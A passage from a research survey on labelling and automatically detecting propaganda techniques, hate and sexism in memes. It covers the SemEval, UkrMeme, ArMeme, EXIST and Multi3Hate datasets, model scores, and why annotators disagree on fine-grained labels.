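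Technique labels still depend partly on intent, because some of the definitions mention it. A smear is an "effort" to damage a reputation, and obfuscation means using words that are "deliberately" unclear. An annotator who sees a vague caption must still decide whether its author was being evasive or just wrote badly. Other definitions depend on the audience. "Glittering generalities", for example, are words that the target audience values, so the annotator has to guess who that audience is. These guesses are smaller than those needed to judge the whole meme, since they concern what the meme appears to do and not who is behind it.

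Some researchers have a model guess the intent behind a meme before it labels techniques. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to take the creator's perspective, infer what belief or emotion the meme is meant to produce, and then choose techniques. A prompt by Kmainasi and colleagues has a model decide whether propaganda is present before it names any techniques. With either prompt, a wrong guess at the first step can make the technique labels wrong too.

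### The 22 techniques

Propaganda researchers have long made lists like this one. Clyde Miller named seven techniques in 1939, and later authors listed as many as 24. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted three earlier lists, including one of 18 techniques for news articles. The groups in the table are only a rough guide. Most of the examples come from the annotators' guidelines.

| Group | Technique | Meaning | Example |
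|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking people | Smears | damaging a reputation | suggesting that only the media kept Joe Biden's campaign alive |
| | Name calling or labeling | using a label that the audience hates or admires | "Bush the Lesser" |
| | Doubt | questioning somebody's credibility | "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" |
| | Whataboutism | accusing an opponent of hypocrisy instead of answering | answering criticism of a country's human rights record by mentioning American slavery |
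| | Reductio ad Hitlerum | linking an idea to people the audience hates | "Do you know who else was doing that? Hitler!" |
| Stirring emotion | Loaded language | using emotional words | "childish shouting" |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | making something seem bigger or smaller than it is | calling an insult just a joke |
| | Appeal to fear or prejudice | building support through anxiety or preconceptions | "We must stop those refugees as they are terrorists." |
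| | Flag-waving | playing on feeling for a nation or group | promising that a war will improve the country's future |
| | Glittering generalities | attaching words or symbols the audience values | "peace", "freedom" |
| | Slogans | using a short, striking phrase | "Make America great again!" |
| | Appeal to strong emotions | using an emotional picture | a picture that stirs patriotic feelings |
| | Transfer | projecting the qualities of one thing onto another | a hammer and sickle beside two Republican politicians |
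| Weak reasoning | Causal oversimplification | naming one cause where there are several | blaming a new president for petrol prices |
| | Black-and-white fallacy or dictatorship | presenting two options, or only one, as the only possibilities | "You must be a Republican or Democrat." |
| | Appeal to authority | treating an authority's word as proof | citing Serena Williams on foreign policy |
| | Bandwagon | urging people to join because others have | "90% of citizens support our initiative. You should." |
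| | Straw man | refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view | treating disbelief in gods as a theory of how the universe began |
| Avoiding the argument | Red herring | bringing in irrelevant material | answering a question about crime with talk of economic growth |
| | Obfuscation | being deliberately unclear | sliding from "listen to victims" to "do whatever they demand" |
| | Thought-terminating cliché | closing a discussion with a stock phrase | "It is what it is" |
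| | Repetition | repeating a message until people accept it | the same phrase several times in one caption |

Annotators could apply 20 of these to words or pictures, but could apply transfer and appeal to strong emotions only to pictures. This is probably because other labels already cover the verbal versions. Emotional wording counts as loaded language, and a verbal comparison with a hated group counts as reductio ad Hitlerum. Transfer also tends to be highly visual. The hammer and sickle, for example, links the two Republicans to communism without a claim that a viewer could dispute.

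Many of the techniques are common in innocent speech. Name calling includes flattering labels, and the guidelines give "Better late than never" as an example of a thought-terminating cliché.

### Text first, then the picture

Dimitrov and colleagues collected their memes in 2020 from public Facebook groups about politics, vaccines, Covid-19 and gender equality. A team of six then worked in five phases:

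1. *Filtering and text editing.* Software extracted each caption and an annotator corrected it. Annotators also removed unsuitable memes, including cartoons, low-quality images and memes with no propaganda technique.
2. *Text annotation.* Three annotators, working independently, read only the caption and marked the techniques and the exact words that expressed them.
3. *Text consolidation.* All six members discussed every caption, including those on which the annotators had agreed, and settled the labels.
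4. *Annotation of the whole meme.* The three annotators looked at the picture and caption together, with the agreed text labels in front of them, and searched for all 22 techniques.
5. *Consolidation of the whole meme.* The six discussed every meme again.

The team would have liked to label the pictures alone too, but the captions are printed on them.

In phase 2, annotators would have seen the corridor meme only as "They get treated first. We wait." They could fairly have marked nothing, because without the hospital there is hardly any argument to assess. Comparing the labels from phases 3 and 5 gives an idea of how often this happens. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, published the number of memes with each technique before and after annotators saw the picture:

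| Technique | Caption only | Whole meme |
|---|---|---|
| Smears | 263 | 602 |
| Loaded language | 489 | 492 |
| Name calling or labeling | 300 | 347 |
| Glittering generalities | 44 | 112 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 57 | 91 |
| Transfer | – | 95 |
| Appeal to strong emotions | – | 90 |
| All 22 techniques | 1,642 | 2,488 |

The total number of labels rises by about half when the picture is added to the caption. Smears account for 339 of the 846 extra labels, and the two picture-only techniques account for another 185. Loaded language hardly changes, as expected, since it depends on word choice. The original paper on the 950 memes gives a higher total for the captions, 2,119, because it counts repeated uses within a caption. This makes loaded language appear to drop from 761 to 492 when the picture is added.

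The pictures may not account for the whole increase. In phase 4 the annotators also reread each caption, so they could have noticed techniques they had missed the first time. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed some annotators to reread the captions without the pictures.

### Results on the 950 memes

The average meme has 2.6 techniques, and one has eight. Smears appear in 63% of memes, loaded language in 52% and name calling in 37%, and 178 memes have all three. Bandwagon appears in only five memes, and red herring and obfuscation in seven each. A test set of 200 memes will have one or two examples of each of these rare techniques, too few to tell whether a model can recognise them.

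Dimitrov and colleagues tested several models from that period. Visual BERT COCO, which had also led Kiela and colleagues' tests, did best, with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.483. BERT, which read only the caption, scored 0.377. They conclude that detecting the techniques requires both picture and text. But BERT had the higher macro-averaged F1, 0.156 against 0.119, so the picture seems to have helped mainly with common techniques. That fits the annotation counts, where smears gained the most labels once annotators saw the picture.

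The same memes were the basis of a competition at SemEval, a yearly series of contests in automatic language analysis. Twenty-two teams submitted results for at least one of three subtasks:

| Subtask | Winning team | Winner's F1 | Baseline's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the techniques in the caption | MinD | 0.593 | 0.374 (always "loaded language") |
| Also mark the words that express them | Volta | 0.482 | 0.010 (random) |
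| Name the techniques in the whole meme | Alpha | 0.581 | 0.354 (always "smears") |

The second subtask gives credit for partial matches. Suppose an annotator marks "stupid and petty" as loaded language and a system marks only "stupid". The system's precision is 1 because everything it marked is right, but its recall is 0.375 because it found only 6 of the 16 characters. Its F1 is therefore 0.55. A moderator could use these spans to check a label quickly, as they could with the caption phrases in Meme3W.

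The winners mostly combined several models. MinD averaged the outputs of five language models and added simple rules, such as marking "repetition" when any pair of words appeared more than three times. Alpha's system for whole memes combined language models with models that analyse regions of the picture.

Some of the gap between Alpha's 0.581 and Visual BERT's 0.483 may come from differences in the evaluation. Both papers describe a test set of 200 memes, yet always answering "smears" scored 0.290 in one and 0.354 in the other. Alpha's macro-averaged F1 was only 0.273, so it did poorly on many of the techniques. The team LT3-UGent came second by that measure, with 0.264, although it ranked fourteenth of 15 in the official results, below the "smears" baseline.

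The corpus can test whether a model picks the right techniques, but it has too few memes without any technique to test well whether a model recognises them, which better models can't fix. Only 36 of the 950 memes (4%) have none, because the annotators removed memes without techniques in phase 1. A detector that found some technique in every meme would therefore rarely be wrong to do so on this corpus, but it would flag far too much on a real platform, where many posts are plain jokes.

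### A hierarchy and a yes-or-no question

In *SemEval-2024 Task 4*, Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger competition and added memes that used no propaganda technique. They collected 10,000 English memes for the technique subtasks and another 2,250 for a yes-or-no subtask, including 750 with no technique. They also tested teams on memes in Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic, without telling them in advance which languages to expect.

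The 22 techniques were now at the bottom of a hierarchy. Its top level has the three classical means of persuasion: ethos (credibility), pathos (emotion) and logos (reasoning). Ethos has a branch for ad hominem attacks. Logos divides into justification and reasoning, and reasoning divides into distraction and simplification. A system that detects simplification in a meme but can't identify the specific technique can output "simplification" and get partial credit under a measure called hierarchical F1.

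Teams could name the techniques in the caption, name those in the whole meme, or say whether the meme used any technique. The organisers called memes with a technique "propagandistic" and the rest "non propagandistic". These labels are misleading, because the annotators looked for techniques and did not judge intent. Several of the organisers had argued in 2021 that using a technique does not make a meme propaganda.

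The table gives the best score in each subtask, with the baseline score in brackets. The baseline always predicts "smears" for the techniques and "propagandistic" for the yes-or-no question.

| Language | Techniques in the caption, hierarchical F1 | Techniques in the whole meme, hierarchical F1 | Any technique, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.752 (0.369) | 0.746 (0.447) | 0.810 (0.400) |
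| Bulgarian | 0.568 (0.284) | 0.627 (0.500) | 0.671 (0.444) |
| Macedonian | 0.512 (0.307) | 0.637 (0.555) | 0.686 (0.474) |
| Arabic | 0.476 (0.359) | 0.526 (0.486) | 0.615 (0.414) |

The yes-or-no baselines here are calculated from the label counts and are higher than the published ones. Dimitrov and colleagues say their baseline always gives the most frequent answer, "propagandistic", but their English score of 0.250 is the score for always answering "non propagandistic".

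The results in the other languages look much weaker against the correct baseline. A system that labelled every meme "propagandistic" would be right for 90% of the Macedonian memes and 71% of the Arabic ones, while the winning systems were right for 84% and 63%. Their macro-F1 was higher than the baseline's only because they recognised some of the memes without propaganda techniques. The Macedonian test set has only ten such memes, so its scores are also imprecise.

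HierarchyEverywhere was the best system at naming techniques in whole English memes, although it used only the captions. It trained on extra text datasets and scored 0.746, well ahead of the second-placed 0.707. This is surprising because annotators had again found many more techniques with the picture (23,052 labels) than without it (16,629). A language model may be able to predict some of the visual techniques from the names and topics in a caption. But the same team came sixteenth on the yes-or-no question, with an accuracy of 66.2%, slightly worse than answering "propagandistic" every time. A system that is good at naming techniques can evidently still be poor at recognising memes that contain none.

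The mix of labels had also changed since 2021. Loaded language fell from 52% of English memes to 26%, while appeal to authority rose from 4% to 13%. The list of techniques and the annotation process were the same, so either the memes or how annotators applied the definitions must have differed, as with MAMI's training and test sets.

Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, without training examples, did worse at assigning these labels than smaller models trained on the task. The large models were more useful for writing explanations of the memes, which the team added to a smaller model's training data. These explanations worked about as well as explanations from people, though the comparison slightly favours the large models because people had explained only 1,000 of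 the 7,000 training memes. Generating explanations for 9,500 memes cost between $3 and $30, depending on the model, while crowd workers charged about $1,100 to explain 2,000.

### Ukrainian wartime memes

Translation, culture and topic could all have contributed to the competition's lower scores outside English. *UkrMeme* (Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova, 2026) separated some of these causes. It collected 200 wartime memes from Ukrainian Telegram channels and an online archive. Two native speakers labelled them with the 22 techniques or "No Propaganda", and their agreement was only moderate.

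For comparison, the team translated the 200 test memes from the 2021 corpus into Ukrainian. Software removed each English caption and filled in the picture behind it, GPT-5 translated the text, and software placed the translation on the image. The team discarded memes with badly placed text, damaged pictures or wrong translations, which left 158. It then tested four models on the English originals, the translations and the native Ukrainian memes, without giving the models training examples. The scores are micro-averaged hierarchical F1 for models that received both the image and its text.

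| Model | English originals | Translated into Ukrainian | Native Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.603 | 0.613 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.566 | 0.569 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.577 | 0.537 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.548 | 0.523 | 0.342 |
| Random guessing by label frequency | – | 0.376 | 0.256 |

Language alone explains very little of the fall. Translation had almost no effect on the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma and lowered those of the Qwen models by at most 0.04, but all four models scored at least 0.18 lower on the native memes than on the translated ones. Part of this drop comes from the different mix of labels, which also made random guessing less successful, but GPT-4.1-mini's lead over guessing still shrank from 0.24 to 0.13. All four are small models, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

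Andrushko and colleagues give two main explanations. The translated memes still concern American politics, which is well represented in training data, while the native ones require knowledge of Ukrainian culture and the war. The native set also has many more memes without any technique, compared with two among the 158 translations, and models often wrongly assigned techniques to them. In memes that annotators had marked "No Propaganda", Qwen3-VL-4B labelled loaded language in 36, slogans in 31 and exaggeration in 29. It seems to have treated emotional wartime content as persuasion by default. The 2021 corpus has too few memes without a technique to have revealed this problem.

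The models also confused similar techniques. Andrushko and colleagues asked the Qwen models which words had led to each answer, then used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the answer back through the network to the words that had influenced it most. In many of the worst cases, the two lists of words overlapped heavily. The team concludes that the models often found the relevant words but gave them the wrong label, such as smears instead of name calling. The overlap shows that the models' explanations matched their internal workings, but it can't prove that the words were the right ones.

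Andrushko and colleagues treat these memes as "grassroots resilience", humour that ordinary people use to cope with the war and keep up morale, rather than assuming they are propaganda. One meme shows a monument to "Vladimir Lenin founding Ukraine" and lists its materials as bronze, granite and Alzheimer's. It is apparently a joke about Vladimir Putin's claim that Lenin created Ukraine. Its labels are smears and loaded language, the same two that many hostile political memes in the English corpus have.

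A technique label therefore doesn't show that a meme is harmful. A platform that removed every meme with smears and loaded language would remove jokes by people under invasion along with attacks on vulnerable groups. Andrushko and colleagues warn against using technique detectors for censorship or political moderation. But their own description of the memes also depends on intent. They cite scholars and journalists who see Ukrainian meme culture as grassroots, but that general observation doesn't establish who made each meme or why.

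### Propaganda and hate in Arabic memes

Researchers working on Arabic memes have mostly kept the overall label, propaganda or not, that Dimitrov and colleagues left out. For *ArMeme*, Alam and colleagues gathered about 129,000 images from social media and had three annotators label a random sample of roughly 6,000. They excluded about 200 images on which the annotators disagreed. Of the 5,725 images in the final dataset, 1,388 (24%) are labelled as propaganda and 3,764 (66%) as not propaganda. The rest are labelled as "other" or as not memes.

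In practice, this verdict seems to depend more on techniques than on intent. Alam and colleagues explain that a play on the Arabic words for "different" and "retarded" is not propaganda because it contains no propaganda techniques. In their example of propaganda, a therapist asks a husband whether his wife controls him, and the wife answers for him. The joke uses a stereotype about controlling wives and has no obvious campaign behind it. Under the 2021 argument, an annotator could label the stereotype but would have no reason to call the meme propaganda.

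For a 2024 competition, described in *ArAIEval Shared Task*, Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues asked teams to find and name persuasion techniques in Arabic tweets and news articles, but only to say whether a meme was propagandistic. Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, in *MemeIntel*, added detail in another way, by explaining in words the verdicts on Arabic propaganda memes and English hateful ones. Explanations can cover reasons that no list of techniques includes, but they are harder to count or score.

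*Propaganda to Hate* used the competition's memes to examine whether propaganda and hate go together. In the test set that a person labelled, about a third of the propagandistic memes were hateful, compared with 23% of the others (98 of 435). The difference of ten percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points, so the two are probably linked, but weakly.

The larger training set can't make this estimate more precise. Alam and colleagues labelled it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which marked only 10% of the memes as hateful, while the human annotator marked 25% of the test memes. Both sets come from the same collection, so most of this gap is probably due to the labelling.

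Researchers also can't tell from the two verdicts which kinds of persuasion accompany hate. Appeals to prejudice may be closely linked to it and slogans hardly at all, but a single "propaganda" label combines them. ArMeme corrected the captions of its propagandistic and non-propagandistic memes partly so that the techniques could later be marked in the text. With those labels, researchers could test each technique's link to hate separately.

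## Whether annotators can agree on finer labels

Researchers can find out which techniques accompany hate only if annotators mark the techniques consistently. When the same annotators have answered both a coarse question and a finer one, they have usually agreed less on the finer one. But agreement on yes-or-no questions also varies widely between datasets, so finer labels don't explain all of the disagreement.

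### Which figures can be compared

Some of the yes-or-no figures come from datasets with no finer labels, or from studies with another purpose. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) had two trained annotators label each of 5,000 tweets with text and a picture. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) collected verdicts on the same 300 memes from people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism, has six annotators for each meme. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent, 2026) reports how far those annotators agreed.

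Every measure except the one in the last row corrects for chance.

| Source | Coarser question | Finer questions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiela and colleagues | hateful or not: 0.68 | – | kappa |
| *Deciphering Implicit Hate* | hateful or not: 0.40 | – | kappa |
| Bui and colleagues | hateful or not: 0.39 to 0.47, by country | – | alpha |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | hateful or not: 0.91 | attack type: 0.75; humor, sarcasm or other: 0.67 | Cohen's kappa |
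| Fersini and colleagues | misogynous or not: 0.58 | type of misogyny: 0.34 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Arcos and colleagues | sexist or not: 0.28 | author's intention: about 0.19; weakest category: 0.10 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Andrushko and colleagues | no technique present: 0.78 | mean of ten techniques: 0.37 | Cohen's kappa |
| Pramanick and colleagues | degree of harm: 0.70 | kind of target: 0.80 | Cohen's kappa |
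| Mathias and colleagues | – | group attacked: 0.77; attack type: 0.66 | alpha |
| Herrmann and colleagues | – | incivility: 0.77 and intolerance: 0.78 between experts; 0.37 to 0.42 between an expert and a non-expert | Cohen's kappa |
| Bollici and colleagues | – | identity: 0.69; ingroup or outgroup: 0.59; role: 0.51 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Sharma and colleagues | – | hero: 0.53; villain: 0.64; victim: 0.49; other: 0.78 | share of memes, not corrected for chance |

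The safest comparisons are within a row, where one team of annotators worked on one collection. Agreement is lower on the finer question in four of the five rows that have both kinds. The Ukrainian memes are the clearest case, because two people answered both questions about the same 200 memes. Andrushko and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.40 for the finer labels, but this includes 0.78 for "no propaganda". The mean for the techniques alone is 0.37, and it covers only ten of the 22 techniques because the team calculated kappa only for labels that at least one annotator had used five times.

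The figures for misogyny are less directly comparable because Fersini and colleagues measured agreement on its types with a version of kappa that gives partial credit when two annotators choose overlapping sets of labels. Agreement on the types was still far lower than agreement on whether a meme was misogynous at all.

HarMeme is the exception, and it shows that agreement can depend more on what annotators are judging than on how many labels they choose from. Its annotators agreed better on the kind of target, which has four possible values, than on the degree of harm, which has three. It is usually clear from a meme whether it attacks a person or a company, but there is no natural boundary between "partially" and "very" harmful.

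Comparing different rows is risky. The yes-or-no figures range from 0.28 to 0.91, a wider spread than the gap within any single row. The annotators also differed, since Kmainasi and colleagues used three trained native speakers, whereas crowd workers labelled the EXIST memes. The teams' descriptions of their figures aren't comparable either, since Kiela and colleagues call 0.68 "moderate" and Kmainasi and colleagues call 0.67 "substantial".

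Kappa also depends on which memes are included. Suppose two annotators agree that 40 memes out of 100 are hateful and 60 are not. Of the 40 hateful memes, both annotators mark 15 as mocking, each marks another 5 alone, and neither marks the remaining 15. Their kappa for mocking is 0.50 over the hateful memes but 0.69 over all 100, because the 60 harmless memes count as agreement that nobody is being mocked. Mathias and colleagues' moderators labelled only memes already marked hateful. If the 0.75 for AHA-Memes covers harmless memes too, the moderators' 0.66 for attack type may reflect equally good agreement.

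Sharma and colleagues considered the usual measures unsuitable for HVVMemes because annotators named different numbers of entities and referred to them in different ways. They calculated a separate score for each role:

$$a = \frac{v_{\text{agr}}}{v_{\text{tot}}}$$

For victims, $v_{\text{tot}}$ is the number of memes in which at least one of the three annotators named a victim, and $v_{\text{agr}}$ is the number in which at least two named the same one. The score is strict in that it ignores memes in which all three saw no victim, but lenient in that one shared victim is enough even if the annotators disagreed about several others. It isn't corrected for chance, so the common role "other" is bound to score high. These scores can't be compared with any of the kappas.

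Even for a single set of annotations, the choice of agreement measure can change how the labels rank. By the Jaccard index, Bollici and colleagues' students agreed best on ingroup or outgroup (0.79), then on identity (0.66) and role (0.53). By kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, identity comes first and role is still last. Annotators will often agree on ingroup or outgroup by chance, because there are only two options and most of the memes show only an outgroup.

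### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can understand a meme the same way and still label it differently. In one IRON-Meme example, an annotator labelled Democrats both villain and loser, a second chose only villain and a third only loser. These labels are compatible, and the team kept both roles because each had two votes. People who can choose any number of labels from a long list tend to stop once they have found one or two that fit. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label would probably catch many of the missing ones, but answering 22 questions per meme would be slow and tedious.

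Other disagreements arise because some annotators lack background knowledge. One meme in Multi3Hate has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". Police in Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints after New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute over refugees. Only the German annotators judged the meme to be hate speech. An annotator who has never heard of that night can't name the target or the attack type either, so finer labels don't resolve this kind of disagreement.

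Annotators may also judge from different perspectives. Under EXIST's rules, a message counts as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. An annotator using the ordinary meaning of the word would label a feminist meme about a sexist boss "not sexist", which may be one reason agreement was only 0.28. Annotators then decide whether a meme expresses sexism or condemns it, which can be unclear when the meme is ironic. Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent such confusion by telling annotators to take the meme author's perspective. In 98% of the memes where any annotator named an entity, at least two named the same one, so they mostly agreed on whom a meme was about. They disagreed about how the meme portrayed those entities.

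Overlapping definitions reduce agreement further. In EXIST, annotators agreed least on "misogyny and non-sexual violence", with a kappa of 0.10. The category covers expressions of hatred towards women as well as violence, and an annotator could see hatred in a meme that belongs under objectification or stereotyping. In the Ukrainian memes, agreement was 0.34 for name calling and 0.15 for loaded language. An insulting name is usually an emotional word too, so one annotator may record both techniques and another only name calling.

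Andrushko and colleagues blame the 0.15 on rarity instead. Rarity does lower kappa, even when annotators are equally careful. Suppose each of two annotators finds a technique in 80% of the memes that contain it and wrongly sees it in 5% of the others, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If half the memes contain the technique, they agree on 79% of memes and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% contain it, they agree on 89% but kappa falls to 0.33. A low kappa for a rare label is therefore weak evidence that the label is poorly defined. But rarity can't explain the low agreement on types of misogyny, which was only 0.34 even though stereotypes appear in more than half of the misogynous memes.

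Agreement depends heavily on annotators' experience with a scheme. Herrmann and colleagues' two experts agreed well on both incivility and intolerance, but each agreed much less with a third annotator, who was trained but not an expert. After the experts met to align their interpretations, the team relabelled the memes on which they had disagreed. If the published kappas were calculated after the relabelling, they overstate how well two experts would agree on memes they had never discussed. Platforms that employ thousands of moderators should probably expect agreement closer to that between the experts and the third annotator.

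Practice can help. In HarMeme's trial run on 200 memes, pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.26 to 0.34 for the degree of harm, and in the final annotation 0.67 to 0.75. Agreement on IRON-Meme rose while the team was still revising its codebook and then levelled off. But practice did much less for roles in HVVMemes:

| Role | Trial run, both topics | Full annotation: Covid-19 | Full annotation: politics | After consolidation, average |
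|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Villain | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Victim | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Other | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

After the trial run, the annotators received feedback, formal definitions and instructions for difficult cases. Agreement on victims then rose only slightly and agreement on heroes fell, though the trial covered just 250 memes. Most of the improvement for victims came later, when a consolidator helped settle disagreements.

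### What the remedies hide

The consolidated figure of 0.49 for victims measures how far annotators agreed after help from somebody whose job was to bring them together. A new annotator working alone would be more likely to match the others at the earlier level of 0.21 to 0.24. Discussion can reveal a missed label or supply a fact, but it can also let the most senior or most stubborn person win, and the final labels look the same either way. Dimitrov and colleagues' team of six discussed every meme, and in UkrMeme a single curator settled disputes, so neither dataset's final labels show which memes were controversial.

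Majority voting is quicker, but it treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. Fersini and colleagues' kappa of 0.58 allows a rough estimate of how many votes were split. If about half of all answers were "misogynous", two annotators would agree on half the memes by chance, and a kappa of 0.58 means that they actually agreed on about 79%. Only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees in a two-to-one vote, so only about 68% of the memes would have had a unanimous vote. For the other memes, nearly a third of the total, the label would have changed if one annotator in the majority had answered differently.

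When the three annotators aren't equally experienced, two of them can also effectively decide the vote. Herrmann and colleagues' two experts agreed on about nine memes in ten, so the third annotator's answer had no effect on those.

With more annotators, organisers have to decide how many votes are enough. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) requires at least four votes for the yes-or-no question, three for the author's intention and only two for each category. A meme with six annotators can have the label "objectification" even though four of them didn't choose it. The low threshold is understandable, because a higher one would leave many memes without any category, but it means that detectors are trained to treat some minority opinions as correct.

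Sharma and colleagues put doubtful cases in an "other" class, which avoids forcing a choice. Annotators agreed more on this class than on any real role, but they were partly agreeing that a portrayal was unclear. Mathias and colleagues offered "not sure" as a separate answer, which is better because it separates doubt from neutrality. But a majority vote on the final labels still removes a single annotator's doubts.

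Some teams drop disputed memes. Bollici and colleagues' students labelled 1,410 memes, and for 1,112 of them two students shared at least one combination of identity, side and role. The team excluded two more and published 1,110, dropping about a fifth of the memes. The published kappas probably cover all 1,410, because the percentages of perfect agreement correspond to whole numbers of memes only with that total. The models' scores come only from memes on which people could agree, so they would probably be lower on the full set.

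The memes that Bollici and colleagues dropped weren't always difficult. For one about ocean temperature, one student labelled climate activists as ingroup and sage, another labelled them as ingroup and winner, and a third labelled climate deniers as outgroup and fool. All three apparently thought the meme took the activists' side, but no two recorded the same full combination of labels, so the team discarded it. If the team had counted votes on identity, side and role separately, it could have kept "climate activist" and "ingroup" and left the role open.

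A newer remedy is to replace the human annotators with AI models. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), three models independently label each meme as hateful or not, and label the hateful ones using eight categories. An arbiter component checks how far they agree. This is cheap, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds. The models may also share one country's standards. Bui and colleagues tested five vision-language models in 50 combinations of model, language and input, and in 42 of them the answers matched the American annotators best.

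### Should disagreement be removed at all?

These remedies all treat disagreement as a fault, but the EXIST organisers treat it as information about how people see a post. They adopted this approach, known as "learning with disagreement", for tweets in 2023, and *Overview of EXIST 2024* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024) extended it to memes.

In this approach, a system gives a probability for each label, and the organisers compare it with the share of annotators who chose that label. If four of six annotators call a meme sexist, the correct answer is 0.67. A system that answers 0.65 does better than one that answers 0.95, although a conventional test would count both as right. If the annotators split three to three, the correct answer is 0.5, whereas conventional scoring has to leave the meme out. Arcos and colleagues count 614 such ties among the 3,984 training memes, or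 15%.

The same method works for the finer labels. According to ODESIA's *EXIST-2024*, a page on a Spanish benchmarking site, the 2024 competition scored predicted categories of sexist memes against the share of annotators who chose each category. Annotators can choose several categories, so the shares for one meme can add up to more than 1.

The official score is a version of the information contrast measure, or ICM. For conventional labels, its formula is

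$$\text{ICM}(s,g) = 2\,IC(s) + 2\,IC(g) - 3\,IC(s \cup g)$$

where $s$ is the system's set of labels, $g$ is the annotators' set and $IC$ is information content, which is higher for rarer labels. Suppose half of all memes are sexist and one in eight is both sexist and objectifying. In bits, "sexist" alone is worth 1 and the two labels together are worth 3. For a meme with both labels, a system that gives both scores 3, one that gives only "sexist" scores −1, and one that gives no label scores −3. Plaza and colleagues prefer this to F1 because F1 penalises confusing two kinds of sexism as heavily as missing the sexism altogether. A modified version, ICM-Soft, takes shares of annotators in place of fixed labels.

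Six annotators are a very small sample, which weakens this approach. If four of six call a meme sexist, the share among all similar annotators could plausibly be between 30% and 90%. The shares a system has to predict are therefore partly due to chance. They also don't distinguish careless annotators from those with a considered minority view, and with a kappa of 0.28 there may be many of both.

One response is to collect evidence that doesn't depend on stated opinions. Arcos and colleagues recorded eye movements, heart rate and brain activity from 16 people, eight in each of two experiments, while they viewed the EXIST memes. People spent an average of 13.7 seconds on memes that were not sexist, 15.8 on directly sexist ones and 17.6 on those that condemned sexism. Adding the recordings to a detector raised its AUROC by 3.4%, to 0.794. The 2026 competition also includes such data, according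 to CLEF's *EXIST* page. But Arcos and colleagues trained and tested the detector on majority labels, so the recordings helped it predict the majority opinion, not determine who was right when annotators disagreed.

A better way to tell differences of opinion from carelessness is to check whether disagreement follows differences between groups. Bui and colleagues compared annotators from five countries. They hired 445 native speakers who had spent most of their lives in the country they represented, and gave them a United Nations definition of hate speech. Each meme got at least five labels per country. On average, the majority labels from two countries matched on 74% of memes. The United States and Germany matched on 78%, the United States and India on 67%, and all five countries on only 44%.

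Bui and colleagues also drew pairs of random groups from all the annotators, regardless of nationality, and these disagreed on 21% of memes. Disagreement between groups from different countries was about five percentage points higher on average, and twelve points higher between the United States and India. Culture has a real effect, but most of the disagreement between countries would probably have occurred without it.

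Culture may explain more of the disagreement on some subjects. For memes about LGBTQ+ people, the average match between countries was 61%, and the match between the United States and China was 42%. These memes all concern transgender people and use only three picture templates. The dataset has 300 memes spread over 15 topics, so probably only about 20 are on this topic, too few for the exact percentages to mean much.

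To learn why Americans and Indians disagreed, Bui and colleagues showed the disputed memes to seven people with ties to both countries. About 85% of the reasons they gave were cultural, such as sensitivity about minorities or a stereotype that exists in only one of the countries. Another 10% concerned ambiguous cases, and 5% were language errors. The 85% is probably too high, because anyone asked to explain why people from two countries disagreed will naturally think of cultural reasons.

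Multi3Hate records only whether annotators considered each meme hate speech. The American annotators labelled 51% of the memes as hate speech, and the Chinese annotators labelled 63%. The two groups may have seen different targets and attacks in the memes, or they may have seen the same ones but disagreed about what counts as hate speech. Labels for target and attack type would show which explanation is correct.

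Another criticism of Multi3Hate, made in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), is that its memes were originally in English, so its annotators were judging translated internet culture. Wang and colleagues instead tested models on existing collections in six languages and found that translating the captions first made detection worse. They collected no new human labels, so their results show how well models match each collection's labels, not whether people from different cultures would agree.

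Those labels are also less reliable as a standard than they appear. The Arabic set comes from *Propaganda to Hate*, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled most of the memes. Wang and colleagues cite Multi3Hate itself as the source of the 179 German memes, so those "native" memes seem to be translations from English.

### An experiment that would settle it

EXIST comes closest to a direct test, because the same six people answered the coarse and the fine questions about each meme. But they always answered the coarse question first, and nobody answered only that question. The order and layout of questions can change the answers. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study by Kern and colleagues in which agreement was highest when annotators classified tone and content together. A finer scheme might therefore make the yes-or-no answers more consistent, by making annotators think about what they are judging.

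A better experiment would have the same annotators apply both schemes to the same memes, some weeks apart, with half of them starting with the binary label and half with the fine labels. Researchers would keep the disputed memes, allow "not sure" as an answer and measure agreement before any discussion. They would also have to add examples of rare labels such as exclusion.

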